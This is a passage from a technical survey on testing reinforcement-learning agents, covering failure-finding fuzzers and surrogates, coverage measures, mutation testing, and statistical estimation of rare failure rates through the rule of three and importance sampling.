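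The network's predictions were poor by ordinary standards. For Parking, 24% of the configurations it classified as failures had actually failed, and it identified 17% of all failures. Such predictions can still guide a search, which needs only a rough direction. Across parking, a walking humanoid and a driving task, Indago found 50% more failures than a method that used the same network to pick the best of a large random sample.

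The training log has another weakness, which *DreamTest* measured in 2026. The log records whether the agent failed at that point in training, but the agent kept learning afterwards, so these labels can go out of date. Earlier evaluations had treated them as correct. When the finished Parking agent repeated 4,547 logged configurations, 71 of the recorded failures (roughly 60%) became passes and 20 passes became failures, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. Labels also went out of date in the other two tasks, although the driving agent's failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. Some of these changes may be chance, since the outcome of a configuration can vary between runs.

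DreamTest also uses more of the log than Indago, which keeps only the configuration and the result. It trains a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold, on every observation, action and reward. Given a new configuration, the model predicts the agent's action, then the next state, and so on to the end of the episode, without running the simulator or the policy. DreamTest repeats this several times because each predicted episode includes some randomness.

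At each step t, the model predicts the chance d̂ₜ that the episode ends there and a failure score ŷₜ. The score for the episode is

s = Σₜ Sₜ₋₁ · d̂ₜ · ŷₜ

where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode has lasted until then. Suppose an imagined episode has three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and failure scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The chances of ending at each step are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so s = 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425. DreamTest averages this over all the imagined episodes and uses the result to rank configurations.

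Each method in the comparison could submit 50 configurations to the simulator. A failure counted as novel if its configuration didn't match any failure in the training log to four decimal places. With its best search method for each task, DreamTest found more novel failures on average than the best competing surrogate: 14.5 versus 11.2 in Parking (29% more), 21.5 versus 17.6 in Humanoid (22% more), and 12.2 versus 6.8 in DonkeyCar, a driving task (79% more). The Humanoid gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

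Predicting how the episode would unfold mattered most where the outcome depended on a long interaction. Without this step, a measure of how well the model ranked failures above passes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar. In Humanoid, the score barely fell, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the robot's initial pose largely determines whether it will fall over.

When DreamTest used a genetic algorithm that started from known DonkeyCar failures, it produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats from the log, leaving 3.8 new ones. The rule for novelty is still lenient, because a configuration counts as new even if it differs from a logged one only in the third decimal place.

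MDPFuzz and random testing each found fewer than one novel failure on average in Parking under the same limit of 50 runs. This limit favors surrogates, which examine thousands of configurations before choosing 50 to run. A fuzzer depends on running many episodes, and in a fast simulator it can run hundreds of thousands. Surrogates make most sense for physical robots and detailed simulators, where a team may only be able to do 50 runs.

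### Starting with the hardest tasks

Rewards give a search little guidance when the agent is already good, and none in Cart Pole, where all successes score the same. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, Lin and colleagues found that some safe configurations earned low rewards and drew the search away from real failures.

An alternative, Prior Random Testing, uses no feedback. The tester first states which values should make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed for a lander. The method then spreads tests evenly across the range, starting with those values. Even spacing matters because an agent may pass a hard test and fail an easier one.

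For a single parameter between 0 and 1, the method places each new test as far as possible from the existing ones. Suppose there are tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A test at 0.5 would be 0.2 from its nearest neighbour, while a test at 1 would be 0.3 away, so 1 comes next. The method favours the ends of the range because a test there has a neighbour on only one side. This suits tasks that are hardest at the extremes. Mountain Car should be hardest when the car starts at rest in the middle, so Lin and colleagues remapped the range so that the middle came first. With several parameters, the method first sets the one with the largest gap, then looks only at earlier tests with similar values of that parameter, and repeats this for the remaining parameters.

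 Lin and colleagues tried Prior Random Testing on agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They ran each method 20 times and counted the tests it needed to find its first failure:

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

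In Mountain Car, the tester's guess was slightly off. The failures lay to one side of the middle, in an area surrounded by low rewards, which helped MDPFuzz. In Humanoid, the advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant. The method also depends on someone knowing what makes a task hard, which is easier to work out for a lander than for a car in city traffic.

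### Six methods under the same conditions

Developers usually test their own fuzzers on different tasks and with different budgets, often without random testing as a baseline. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers and random testing under the same conditions. The agents they tested failed on 1.1% of random configurations in Mountain Car, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. Each method had 12 hours per run on the same hardware, and they repeated every run five times. The table gives the average number of unique crashes, counting only those in tests that a second policy could pass.

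| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Walker episodes run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 359,301 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 444,764 |
| Quality-diversity | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 131,919 |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 100,906 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 87,379 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 7,413 |

The methods' speed explains much of their ranking. SeqDivFuzz's comparisons took so long that it ran only one-sixtieth as many walker episodes as random testing. Quality-diversity search had the highest crash rate per episode on the walker, at 5.6%, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing, so it might rank first in a slower simulator.

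CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early because they discard seeds aggressively. In all five walker runs, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes, the same as its number of starting seeds, which suggests that its rules for discarding seeds determined the total.

The CARLA results are less certain because they come from only five runs, and MDPFuzz's crash count varied widely between them. Its standard deviation was about 160 crashes, or 55% of its average, compared with 4.5% for random testing.

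The ranking also depends on the definition of a unique crash. Kang and colleagues count two crashes separately if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two nearby positions for different reasons, such as misjudging the situation or reacting slowly. But random testing found unique crashes in 1.8% of walker episodes, about the same as the agent's overall failure rate, so the rule must have counted nearly every fall as unique. A fuzzer can therefore build up a large total by finding one fall and repeatedly making tiny changes to the terrain.

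To measure variety, they grouped similar configurations and similar trajectories, then counted the groups that each method's crashes reached:

| Method | Walker configurations | Walker trajectories | CARLA configurations | CARLA trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Quality-diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
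| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of behaviour. The diffusion model found about a third fewer crashes but five times as many kinds. On the walker, MDPFuzz's crashes were nearly as varied as those from random testing. SeqDivFuzz's walker crashes came from varied terrains but showed only two patterns of behaviour, so varied tests don't guarantee varied failures. These groupings seem to reflect real differences in behaviour. When Kang and colleagues examined examples from two walker groups, the robot fell forwards in one and backwards in the other.

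The number of groups depends on how finely the researcher divides the crashes, so *DreamTest* repeated its comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40. Whether covering more kinds of situation leads to finding more faults is a separate question.

Kang and colleagues also found that the methods seldom failed from the same seeds, which they define as initial states, and they recommend combining a fast fuzzer with one designed for variety. The variety figures support that advice better than the seed comparison does, because two methods that alter continuous numbers would rarely arrive at exactly the same state even if they had found the same weakness.

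### Using the crashes

An engineer can retrain an agent on the crashes that a fuzzer finds. Kang and colleagues retrained the walker agent on 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal episodes, then fuzzed it again for 12 hours. After retraining on crashes from quality-diversity search, the same search found 1,414 crashes instead of 2,418, a drop of 41.5%. The drop was 19.5% for MDPFuzz and zero for CureFuzz.

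A repair needs to be checked with a different search method from the one that found the crashes, because retraining can make an agent do worse against other methods. After the agent was retrained on quality-diversity crashes, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes than before and random testing found 15.1% more. Retraining on CureFuzz's crashes raised the random-testing count by 47.8%. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced the crashes found by all six methods, by 2.0% to 79.5%. He et al. had reported 73% fewer faults after repairing agents with CureFuzz's crashes, but they measured this by running CureFuzz again.

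A retrained agent also needs checking on ordinary configurations. On 1,000 random terrains that Kang and colleagues had set aside, the agent retrained on quality-diversity crashes failed 1.9% of the time, up from 1.6% before retraining. About 15 of its 19 failures were new, so retraining had fixed about 12 of the original 16. The agent retrained on MDPFuzz's crashes improved to 1.3%. Each result differs from the original by only three failures in 1,000 tests, which is too few to show which repair was better.

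Testers can also use crashes to train a monitor, a program that watches an agent and warns of an approaching failure. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on 25-step extracts from walker episodes, taken either just before a crash or at random from a successful run. The classifier was at least 93% accurate even on crashes found by a fuzzer that had not supplied its training data, and its false-alarm rate was usually below 1%.

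These figures probably overstate how useful the monitor would be. The walker may already be falling in the last 25 steps before a crash, so detecting the danger then may be too late to prevent it. Crashes also made up 30% of the data, far more than in normal use. A 300-step episode contains 12 separate extracts, so if each has an independent 0.24% chance of a false alarm, about 3% of safe episodes would set off the monitor. The walker falls in only 1.6% of random episodes, so most alarms would be false.

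## How much of the state space has been covered, and does it matter?

A search can find thousands of failures and still leave large parts of a task untested. For ordinary programs, testers look for such gaps by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during testing. If no test runs the branch of a banking program that handles overdrawn accounts, the tester knows to add one. Full coverage doesn't prove a program correct. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) explains that testers also assume that inputs covering the same code will either all fail or all pass.

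Code coverage shows little about a neural network. The network's code multiplies the observation by a table of weights, applies a simple function to the result, and repeats this for each layer. A single observation therefore runs practically every line, whether the robot is walking steadily or about to fall. What the robot does depends on the values of the network's 690,000 weights.

Code coverage can also miss faults in the hand-written parts of a robot's software. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) point out that many faults take the form "fails to deal with situation X". If nobody wrote any code for overtaking an over-wide vehicle, no unexecuted line will reveal the omission. Tests based on written requirements will miss it too if no requirement covers that situation.

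### What testers count instead

The substitutes for code coverage divide the agent's task into parts and count how many of those parts the tests reached. In the formulas below, vertical bars mean "the number of items in".

- Grid coverage of states divides each state variable into bins, which together form a grid G. If g(s) is the cell containing state s, coverage is |{g(s) : s visited}| / |G|.
- Abstract-state coverage groups states by any chosen rule φ, giving |{φ(s) : s visited}| / |Φ|, where Φ is the set of all groups. STARLA's grouping of states by their Q-values is one such rule.
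- Neuron coverage counts a neuron n as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one observation o in the tests: |{n : out(n, o) > t for some o}| / |N|, where N is the set of all neurons.
- Situation coverage divides up the starting conditions. If c(x) is the class of test x, coverage is |{c(x) : x tested}| / |C|.
- Behaviour coverage divides up trajectories according to what the agent did: |{b(τ) : τ recorded}| / |B|.

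*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) measured behaviour coverage on the walker with a 50 × 50 grid based on the robot's distance from the goal and its hull angle. It also counted the bins that contained at least one failure to measure the variety of faulty behaviour.

### How abstraction changes the percentage

Dividing each of the walker's 15 configuration numbers into ten bins gives a grid of 10¹⁵ cells. The 12-hour random run by Kang and colleagues included 444,764 tests, which covered at most about 4 in every 10 billion cells.

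The robot's observations would need an even larger grid. Dividing each of the 22 readings other than the two leg contacts into ten bins gives 10²² cells, and two robots on the same course would square that number. Many of these cells are physically impossible, for example because no terrain could produce their combination of range readings, but nobody knows how many.

Coarser bins raise the percentage without improving the tests. Mazouni and colleagues also describe the walker's terrain with 15 numbers, but each number has only four possible values (flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump). This gives 4¹⁵ cells, or about 1.07 billion, so 444,764 tests cover up to 0.04% of them, nearly a million times the earlier share. Two bins per number would give only 32,768 cells. The same number of random tests would average about 14 per cell and almost certainly reach 100% coverage.

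A tester could reach that 100% and still miss many crashes. Random testing produced 8,026 crashes, or about one for every four of these cells. Unless the crashes were concentrated in a few cells, most cells with a crash would also contain many passes, and a tester who tried each cell once would usually record a pass. Hawkins and Alexander call the assumption that every situation in a cell leads to the same faulty behaviour the uniformity hypothesis. It fails whenever the abstraction leaves out something important. For example, a Cart Pole grid based only on the cart's position and the pole's angle would put a pole swinging back towards upright in the same cell as one falling outwards.

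Grouping states by Q-values has a different weakness because it relies on the policy's own estimates. If the policy wrongly estimates that a dangerous state is safe, that state may be grouped with safe ones.

*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) reduces the number of cells by projecting all the state variables onto a two-dimensional map. The projection method, t-SNE, is designed to keep similar states close together. Coverage is then the fraction of cells that are occupied. Kusari calls this "pseudo-coverage" because a higher figure is better but doesn't equal actual coverage. The grid's boundaries come from states the agent has already visited, so a region it has never entered may lie outside the grid and not count as a gap.

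### Does coverage predict faults?

Hawkins and Alexander tested this with a simulated car that had to find a target on a road network without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They classified each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the previous junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Six levels for each distance gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 situations. They ran each map seven times, each time with a different fault planted in the car's software. One fault halved the range at which the car could detect road markings.

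The coverage-guided method generated random maps but ran only those that filled an empty cell. It covered about 80% of the situations, compared with 36% for random testing with the same computing time. Both methods found all seven faults. On average, a map revealed 5.05 faults with guidance and 4.50 without it. In further experiments, where coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault (r² = 0.17).

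This is weak evidence against coverage, because the experiment made it hard for any method to do much better than the others. The seven faults were the easy ones from a set of 20, and random testing was already good at finding them. About a third of runs included an accident even without a planted fault, and the experiment counted such accidents as detections.

Guidance did help with the two faults that affected overtaking. The share of runs that revealed each one rose by 16 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five faults. One of the three distances favoured long journeys, which give the car more chances to overtake, so the improvement may have come from longer drives rather than from coverage itself.

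The evidence against neuron coverage is stronger, although it comes from image classifiers. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used four image datasets and five networks. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, so many versions of one mistake would not inflate the total. On natural images, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults. Earlier studies had found a correlation on adversarial images, which researchers alter to mislead a network. A few inputs can also easily produce high neuron coverage, so the score can be near its maximum long before the tests are thorough.

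The diversity of the test images did correlate with faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate network to convert each image into a list of numbers describing its features. They then measured the geometric diversity of a set of images S as

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

where each row of V describes one image. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two rows of length 1 at an angle θ, G = sin²θ. Two very different images at 90° score 1, two similar ones at 10° score 0.03, and duplicates score 0. Testers can calculate this without running the network they are testing. But these networks make one decision at a time, so the result might not carry over to a policy, whose diverse starting configurations can all lead to the same fall.

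The nearest evidence for policies comes from SeqDivFuzz, which steers testing towards unfamiliar states. In Kang and colleagues' figures, it found fewer crashes per test than random testing on the walker (1.3% versus 1.8%) and in CARLA (3.8% versus 6.6%), but more in Mountain Car (1.2% versus 0.9%). SeqDivFuzz is slow, but that can't explain the lower rates per test.

Coverage can still help a tester find gaps. For example, an empty cell would show that no map had a target beside a parked car, although a full cell would prove little. Hawkins and Alexander argue that listing possible situations makes people consider cases they would otherwise forget. Testers who do this are also less likely to repeat the developers' mistaken assumptions. He et al. similarly argue for diverse tests because similar ones cover less of the input space and so miss unusual crashes.

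Mazouni and colleagues ran 5,000 tests with each method, and their results partly support this. In Lunar Lander, a quality-diversity method called MAP-Elites covered 14% more behaviours and 189% more faulty behaviours than random testing. On the walker, it found 30% more failures but not a significantly wider variety of faulty behaviour.

The results also depend on which behaviours the tester chooses to measure. With one pair of measures, Novelty Search, which looks only for new behaviour, found 90% more walker failures than random testing, but with another pair it found about 20% fewer. Different measures of variety can also give conflicting results. In Lunar Lander, the quality-diversity methods covered more faulty behaviours than random testing, but the final states of their failed episodes were up to 30% less spread out. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander first touched the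 ground in many places but then crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

### Testing the decisions that matter most

Coverage measures usually give every cell the same weight, although many of an agent's decisions have no effect on safety. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks states by how much the agent's next action could affect safety. The method requires a safety rule and a model of the environment as a finite-state Markov decision process.

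For each state s, the method calculates an optimistic estimate, e_opt(s), which is the probability of staying safe if the agent makes the best possible choices from then on. The pessimistic estimate, e_pes(s), assumes the worst possible choices. If e_opt(s, a) is the optimistic estimate after taking action a in state s, the importance of the state is

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)]

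Suppose an agent is standing near lava. Its best chance of staying safe is 70% if it steps onto a slippery tile and 100% if it turns away, so the state has a rank of 0.3. In the middle of a safe room, every action leaves a 100% chance, so the rank is 0 and the decision doesn't need testing yet.

The testing loop works as follows:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state safe if e_pes(s) is at least the required probability, and unsafe if e_opt(s) is below it.
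3. Check which action the policy chooses in the highest-ranked states that remain.
4. Remove the other actions in those states from the model, then repeat.

The policy's true probability of staying safe, P_π(s), always lies between the two estimates:

e_pes(s) ≤ P_π(s) ≤ e_opt(s)

This holds because the policy is among those the remaining actions allow. Each round removes actions, so the two estimates can only move closer together. Once the pessimistic estimate for a state meets the requirement, the policy is safe in the model when it starts from that state, whatever it does in unchecked states.

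Pranger and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with 196 states, where an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. By checking the policy's action in only 33 states, they classified 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. Without the ranking, they had to check almost every state. They then tested drone-control policies in a model with 25,517 states and five levels of wind disturbance. Other researchers had designed these policies to be safe, but at the two strongest levels they found 15 and 775 states where a policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed.

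The guarantee applies only to the model, and the method requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many states. For the video game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested 20% of each group. If one test failed, they marked the whole group unsafe. Grouping reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five but removed the guarantee, because a group can pass while an untested state in it is unsafe. The walker has continuous states and motor speeds, so it has no ready-made finite model.

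### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing directly measures whether a set of tests detects faults. In ordinary software, a tester makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if they detect the change. In RL, the tester can change either the training program or the trained agent.

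In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based their mutants on real bugs. They examined 2,787 items from GitHub and question-and-answer sites, defined 15 types of mutation and built eight of them into a tool called μPRL. The mutations include changing the discount factor, cutting training short and altering how long the agent acts at random before it starts learning.

Each mutant needs training from scratch, and because training is random, a mutant may do worse than the original by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore trained ten original agents and ten copies of each mutant. They paired each copy with an original agent so that both trained on the same sequence of starting configurations, as far as their training lengths allowed.

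They then ran the tests on both agents in each pair and compared the numbers of passes and failures with Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how likely such a large difference would be if the two agents had the same failure rate. The suite detects the mutant in that pair if the probability is below 5%. For example, if the original fails 2 of 50 tests, the mutant has to fail at least 10. The killing rate is

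K_R = (pairs in which the suite detects the mutant) / (n − w)

where n is the number of pairs and w is the number in which the original failed more often than the mutant. Leaving out those w pairs may bias the result. It removes pairs in which the mutant was lucky but keeps those in which it was unlucky, so random differences in training can raise the killing rate.

Thomas and colleagues next checked whether the mutants could distinguish a good test suite from a poor one. For the weak suite, they took 200 random tests and kept the 50 that the original agent had handled most comfortably. For the strong suite, they used a neural network to choose 100 tests that were likely to cause failures. They left out mutants that failed almost everywhere, along with those that didn't differ detectably from the original on the training configurations. The table gives the average killing rates, with the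 name of the training algorithm after each task:

| Task | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The mutants clearly separated the strong and weak suites in Lunar Lander and Parking, but in Cart Pole even the weak suite detected many mutants. Thomas and colleagues summarise the difference as sensitivity, (strong − weak) / strong, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 for Humanoid with SAC. However, the strong suite detected the mutants in only 17% of pairs in that case, so a high sensitivity doesn't mean that the strong suite is good enough.

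An earlier tool, RLMutation, produced mutants that barely distinguished the two suites, with a sensitivity of at most 0.04. The RLMutation paper, *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), had found that the definition of "killed" strongly affects the results, and that testing agents in modified environments revealed some mutants that the original training environment did not.

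Mutation testing takes a lot of compute. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700 mutant agents, which would be impractical for a policy that takes weeks to train. The planted faults also tend to make an agent worse in general, so a suite that detects an undertrained agent may still miss a competent one that fails only on a rare kind of terrain.

### Tests that work for more than one policy

Fuzzers usually search for failures of one particular policy, so their tests may be of little use once engineers retrain it. Betten and colleagues measured how well such tests carried over to other policies in four simplified Atari games. Tests designed to defeat one policy caused about 88% of other strong policies to fail in Space Invaders, but only about 25% in Breakout.

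To build a more reusable suite, Betten and colleagues ran each candidate test on 15 policies and applied their solvability check and difficulty score. To keep the suite varied, they arranged the tests in a grid by how differently the policies behaved and how confident the policies were in their first action, then kept only the hardest test in each cell.

They then tried the suite on 20 other policies, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. With candidate tests from MDPFuzz, the new policies failed 60.7% of the selected tests in Seaquest, compared with 49.8% of tests chosen using one policy. The improvement ranged from about 5 to 17 percentage points across the four games.

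Using more policies to choose the tests gives diminishing returns. With m policies, the hardest test that can qualify is one that m − 1 of them fail, so adding another policy raises the maximum difficulty by 1/(m(m + 1)). Going from two policies to three raises it by 0.17, but going from 15 to 16 by only 0.004. The work of running the tests grows in proportion to the number of policies.

In three of the four games, the grid gave Betten and colleagues more varied tests than taking the 2,500 hardest did, but in Breakout the grid's tests were slightly less varied. In Space Invaders, the grid's tests led to about 31 different observations each, compared with 2.3 for the hardest 2,500. In Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the hardest 2,500 tests, while passes on the grid's tests were spread almost evenly among the policies.

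All the policies came from the same training program, so the suite may miss weaknesses that are common in agents trained another way.

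## How are rare failures found and their probability estimated?

To estimate how often a policy would fail in use, the tester must sample configurations as often as they would occur in use, or correct for the difference. This is easy for the walker because its failure rate is 1.6%, so a few thousand random runs give a good estimate. A policy fit for deployment should fail far less often, and even the longest practical test may then contain no failures.

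### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability r in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of r at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

r ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent test episodes without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate r, using the approximation ln(1 − r) ≈ −r for small r. After 300 episodes without a failure, the limit is about 1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such 300-episode tests would finish without a failure. The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate,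 which could be zero.

A short run of tests without a failure is weak evidence that failures are rare. The walker would get through 100 random episodes without a fall about 20% of the time. A single failure in n episodes raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If a team repairs the policy after a failure, it has to restart the episode count. If a company tests 20 versions whose failure rates are all just above the limit, about one will pass by luck.

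### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to test driving. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

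A clean record is the cheapest case. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number observed. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, in miles:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
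|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These benchmarks count deaths, not fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are rarer, and testing against their rate would take more miles. The calculation also assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk and that the software stays unchanged for the whole 12.5 years. In practice, the risk varies from mile to mile, and driving the same dry streets every day provides little evidence about safety on ice. Driverless fleets build up crash records once they carry passengers, but by then someone has already decided to deploy them.

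### A robot that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Simulated episodes cost much less than road miles, but the same arithmetic applies to them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 3 × 110,000 = 330,000 random episodes, while training the agent had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes. A tester who stopped after 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

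Measuring the rate takes far longer than seeing one fall. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, give the relative error of random testing as

√((1 − r) / (n · r))

For small r, this is one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 100 failures, or 11 million humanoid episodes. Uesato and colleagues needed an average of 77 hours of simulation for each failure, so 100 failures would take about 320 days on the same equipment.

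Random testing is also a poor way to choose between good agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never failed, which left no basis for choosing among them. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the latest version was not the safest.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes by testing dangerous configurations more often than they occur, then counting each failure for less. Let p(x) be the probability of configuration x in use, and F(x) the chance that the policy fails from it. The failure rate is r = Σ p(x) F(x), summed over all configurations. The tester instead draws configurations from another distribution, q(x), called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

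r = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · F(x)

This is the average, over configurations drawn from q, of F(x) multiplied by the weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x). The tester can therefore run n episodes from the proposal, record Cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and calculate

r̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Cᵢ

Suppose that a robot meets a wet floor in 1% of episodes, fails in 1% of those, and never fails in the others. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 10,000 random episodes will see one failure on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If all 10,000 episodes use wet floors, about 100 will fail. Wet floors are 100 times as common in this test as in use, so the tester gives each failure a weight of 0.01. The estimate is then 100 × 0.01 / 10,000, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 10%. Random testing would need about a million episodes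 to reach the same precision.

Now suppose that the robot also fails in 1 of every 10,000 episodes on dry floors. The true failure rate becomes 0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or almost 2 in 10,000. A tester who still runs only wet floors will get the same 100 failures and the same estimate of 1 in 10,000, missing about half the true rate. The error bars will be just as narrow as before because they are calculated only from wet-floor results. Weighting can't correct the estimate because q(x) is zero for some configurations that can fail, so the test never samples them.

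### Keeping some ordinary tests

A common safeguard is to mix ordinary configurations into the proposal. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use

q(x) = m · s(x) + (1 − m) · p(x)

where s(x) concentrates on the suspected danger and m is the share of tests that come from it. Since q(x) is at least (1 − m) · p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − m). They use this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds at a chosen confidence level, even after a finite number of tests.

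In the robot example, an even split between wet floors and ordinary draws gives each dry-floor failure a weight of 2. The estimate is then correct on average, but 10,000 episodes will include only about 0.5 dry-floor failures. About 61% of such tests will include none, and their estimates will stay near 1 in 10,000. A single dry-floor failure will raise the estimate to about 3 in 10,000. In this case, the even split removes the built-in error of the wet-floor test but is no more precise than random testing.

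Dietrich and colleagues tried their method on a simulated drone that had to stay within a height range. Their learned danger region missed some failures. With a million simulations, importance sampling gave a bound of 1.38% on the failure rate and ordinary random testing gave 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The gain was small, and these failures were common enough for random testing to measure easily. On a car-braking task, where the danger region was small and easy to learn, the importance-sampling bound approached the true rate much faster than the random-testing bound.

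### Which configurations deserve the most tests?

The best proposal is the one that makes the estimate vary least between repeated tests. That variance depends on the average of w²C² under q. Since C is either 0 or 1, C² = C, and the average is Σ p(x)² F(x) / q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't be smaller than (Σ p(x) √F(x))², and it reaches that minimum when

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √F(x)

Uesato and colleagues prove this result. The square root appears because the same configuration can pass in one run and fail in the next. If the outcome were certain, F(x) would be 0 or 1, and taking its square root would change nothing.

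In the robot example with failures on both kinds of floor, a wet-floor episode is 100 times as likely to fail as a dry-floor one. The formula makes wet floors only 10 times as frequent relative to dry ones, raising them from 1% of tests to about 9%. Even this ideal proposal needs only 40% fewer episodes than random testing, whereas the saving was 100-fold when all the failures occurred on wet floors. Importance sampling therefore helps most when failures are concentrated in a small, recognisable part of the space, but a tester seldom knows beforehand whether they are.

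### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The formula requires an estimate of F(x), but a reliable agent produces almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues used data from training, when the agent was weaker. For each training episode, they recorded the configuration, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. They excluded the earliest episodes, as Indago later did.

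To find a failure, researchers drew 10,000 random poses for a humanoid robot, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell. They used the same method for a driving agent that had to avoid the walls of a race track, drawing 1,000 tracks at a time. Every pose and track came from the ordinary distribution, so each failure could happen in normal use.

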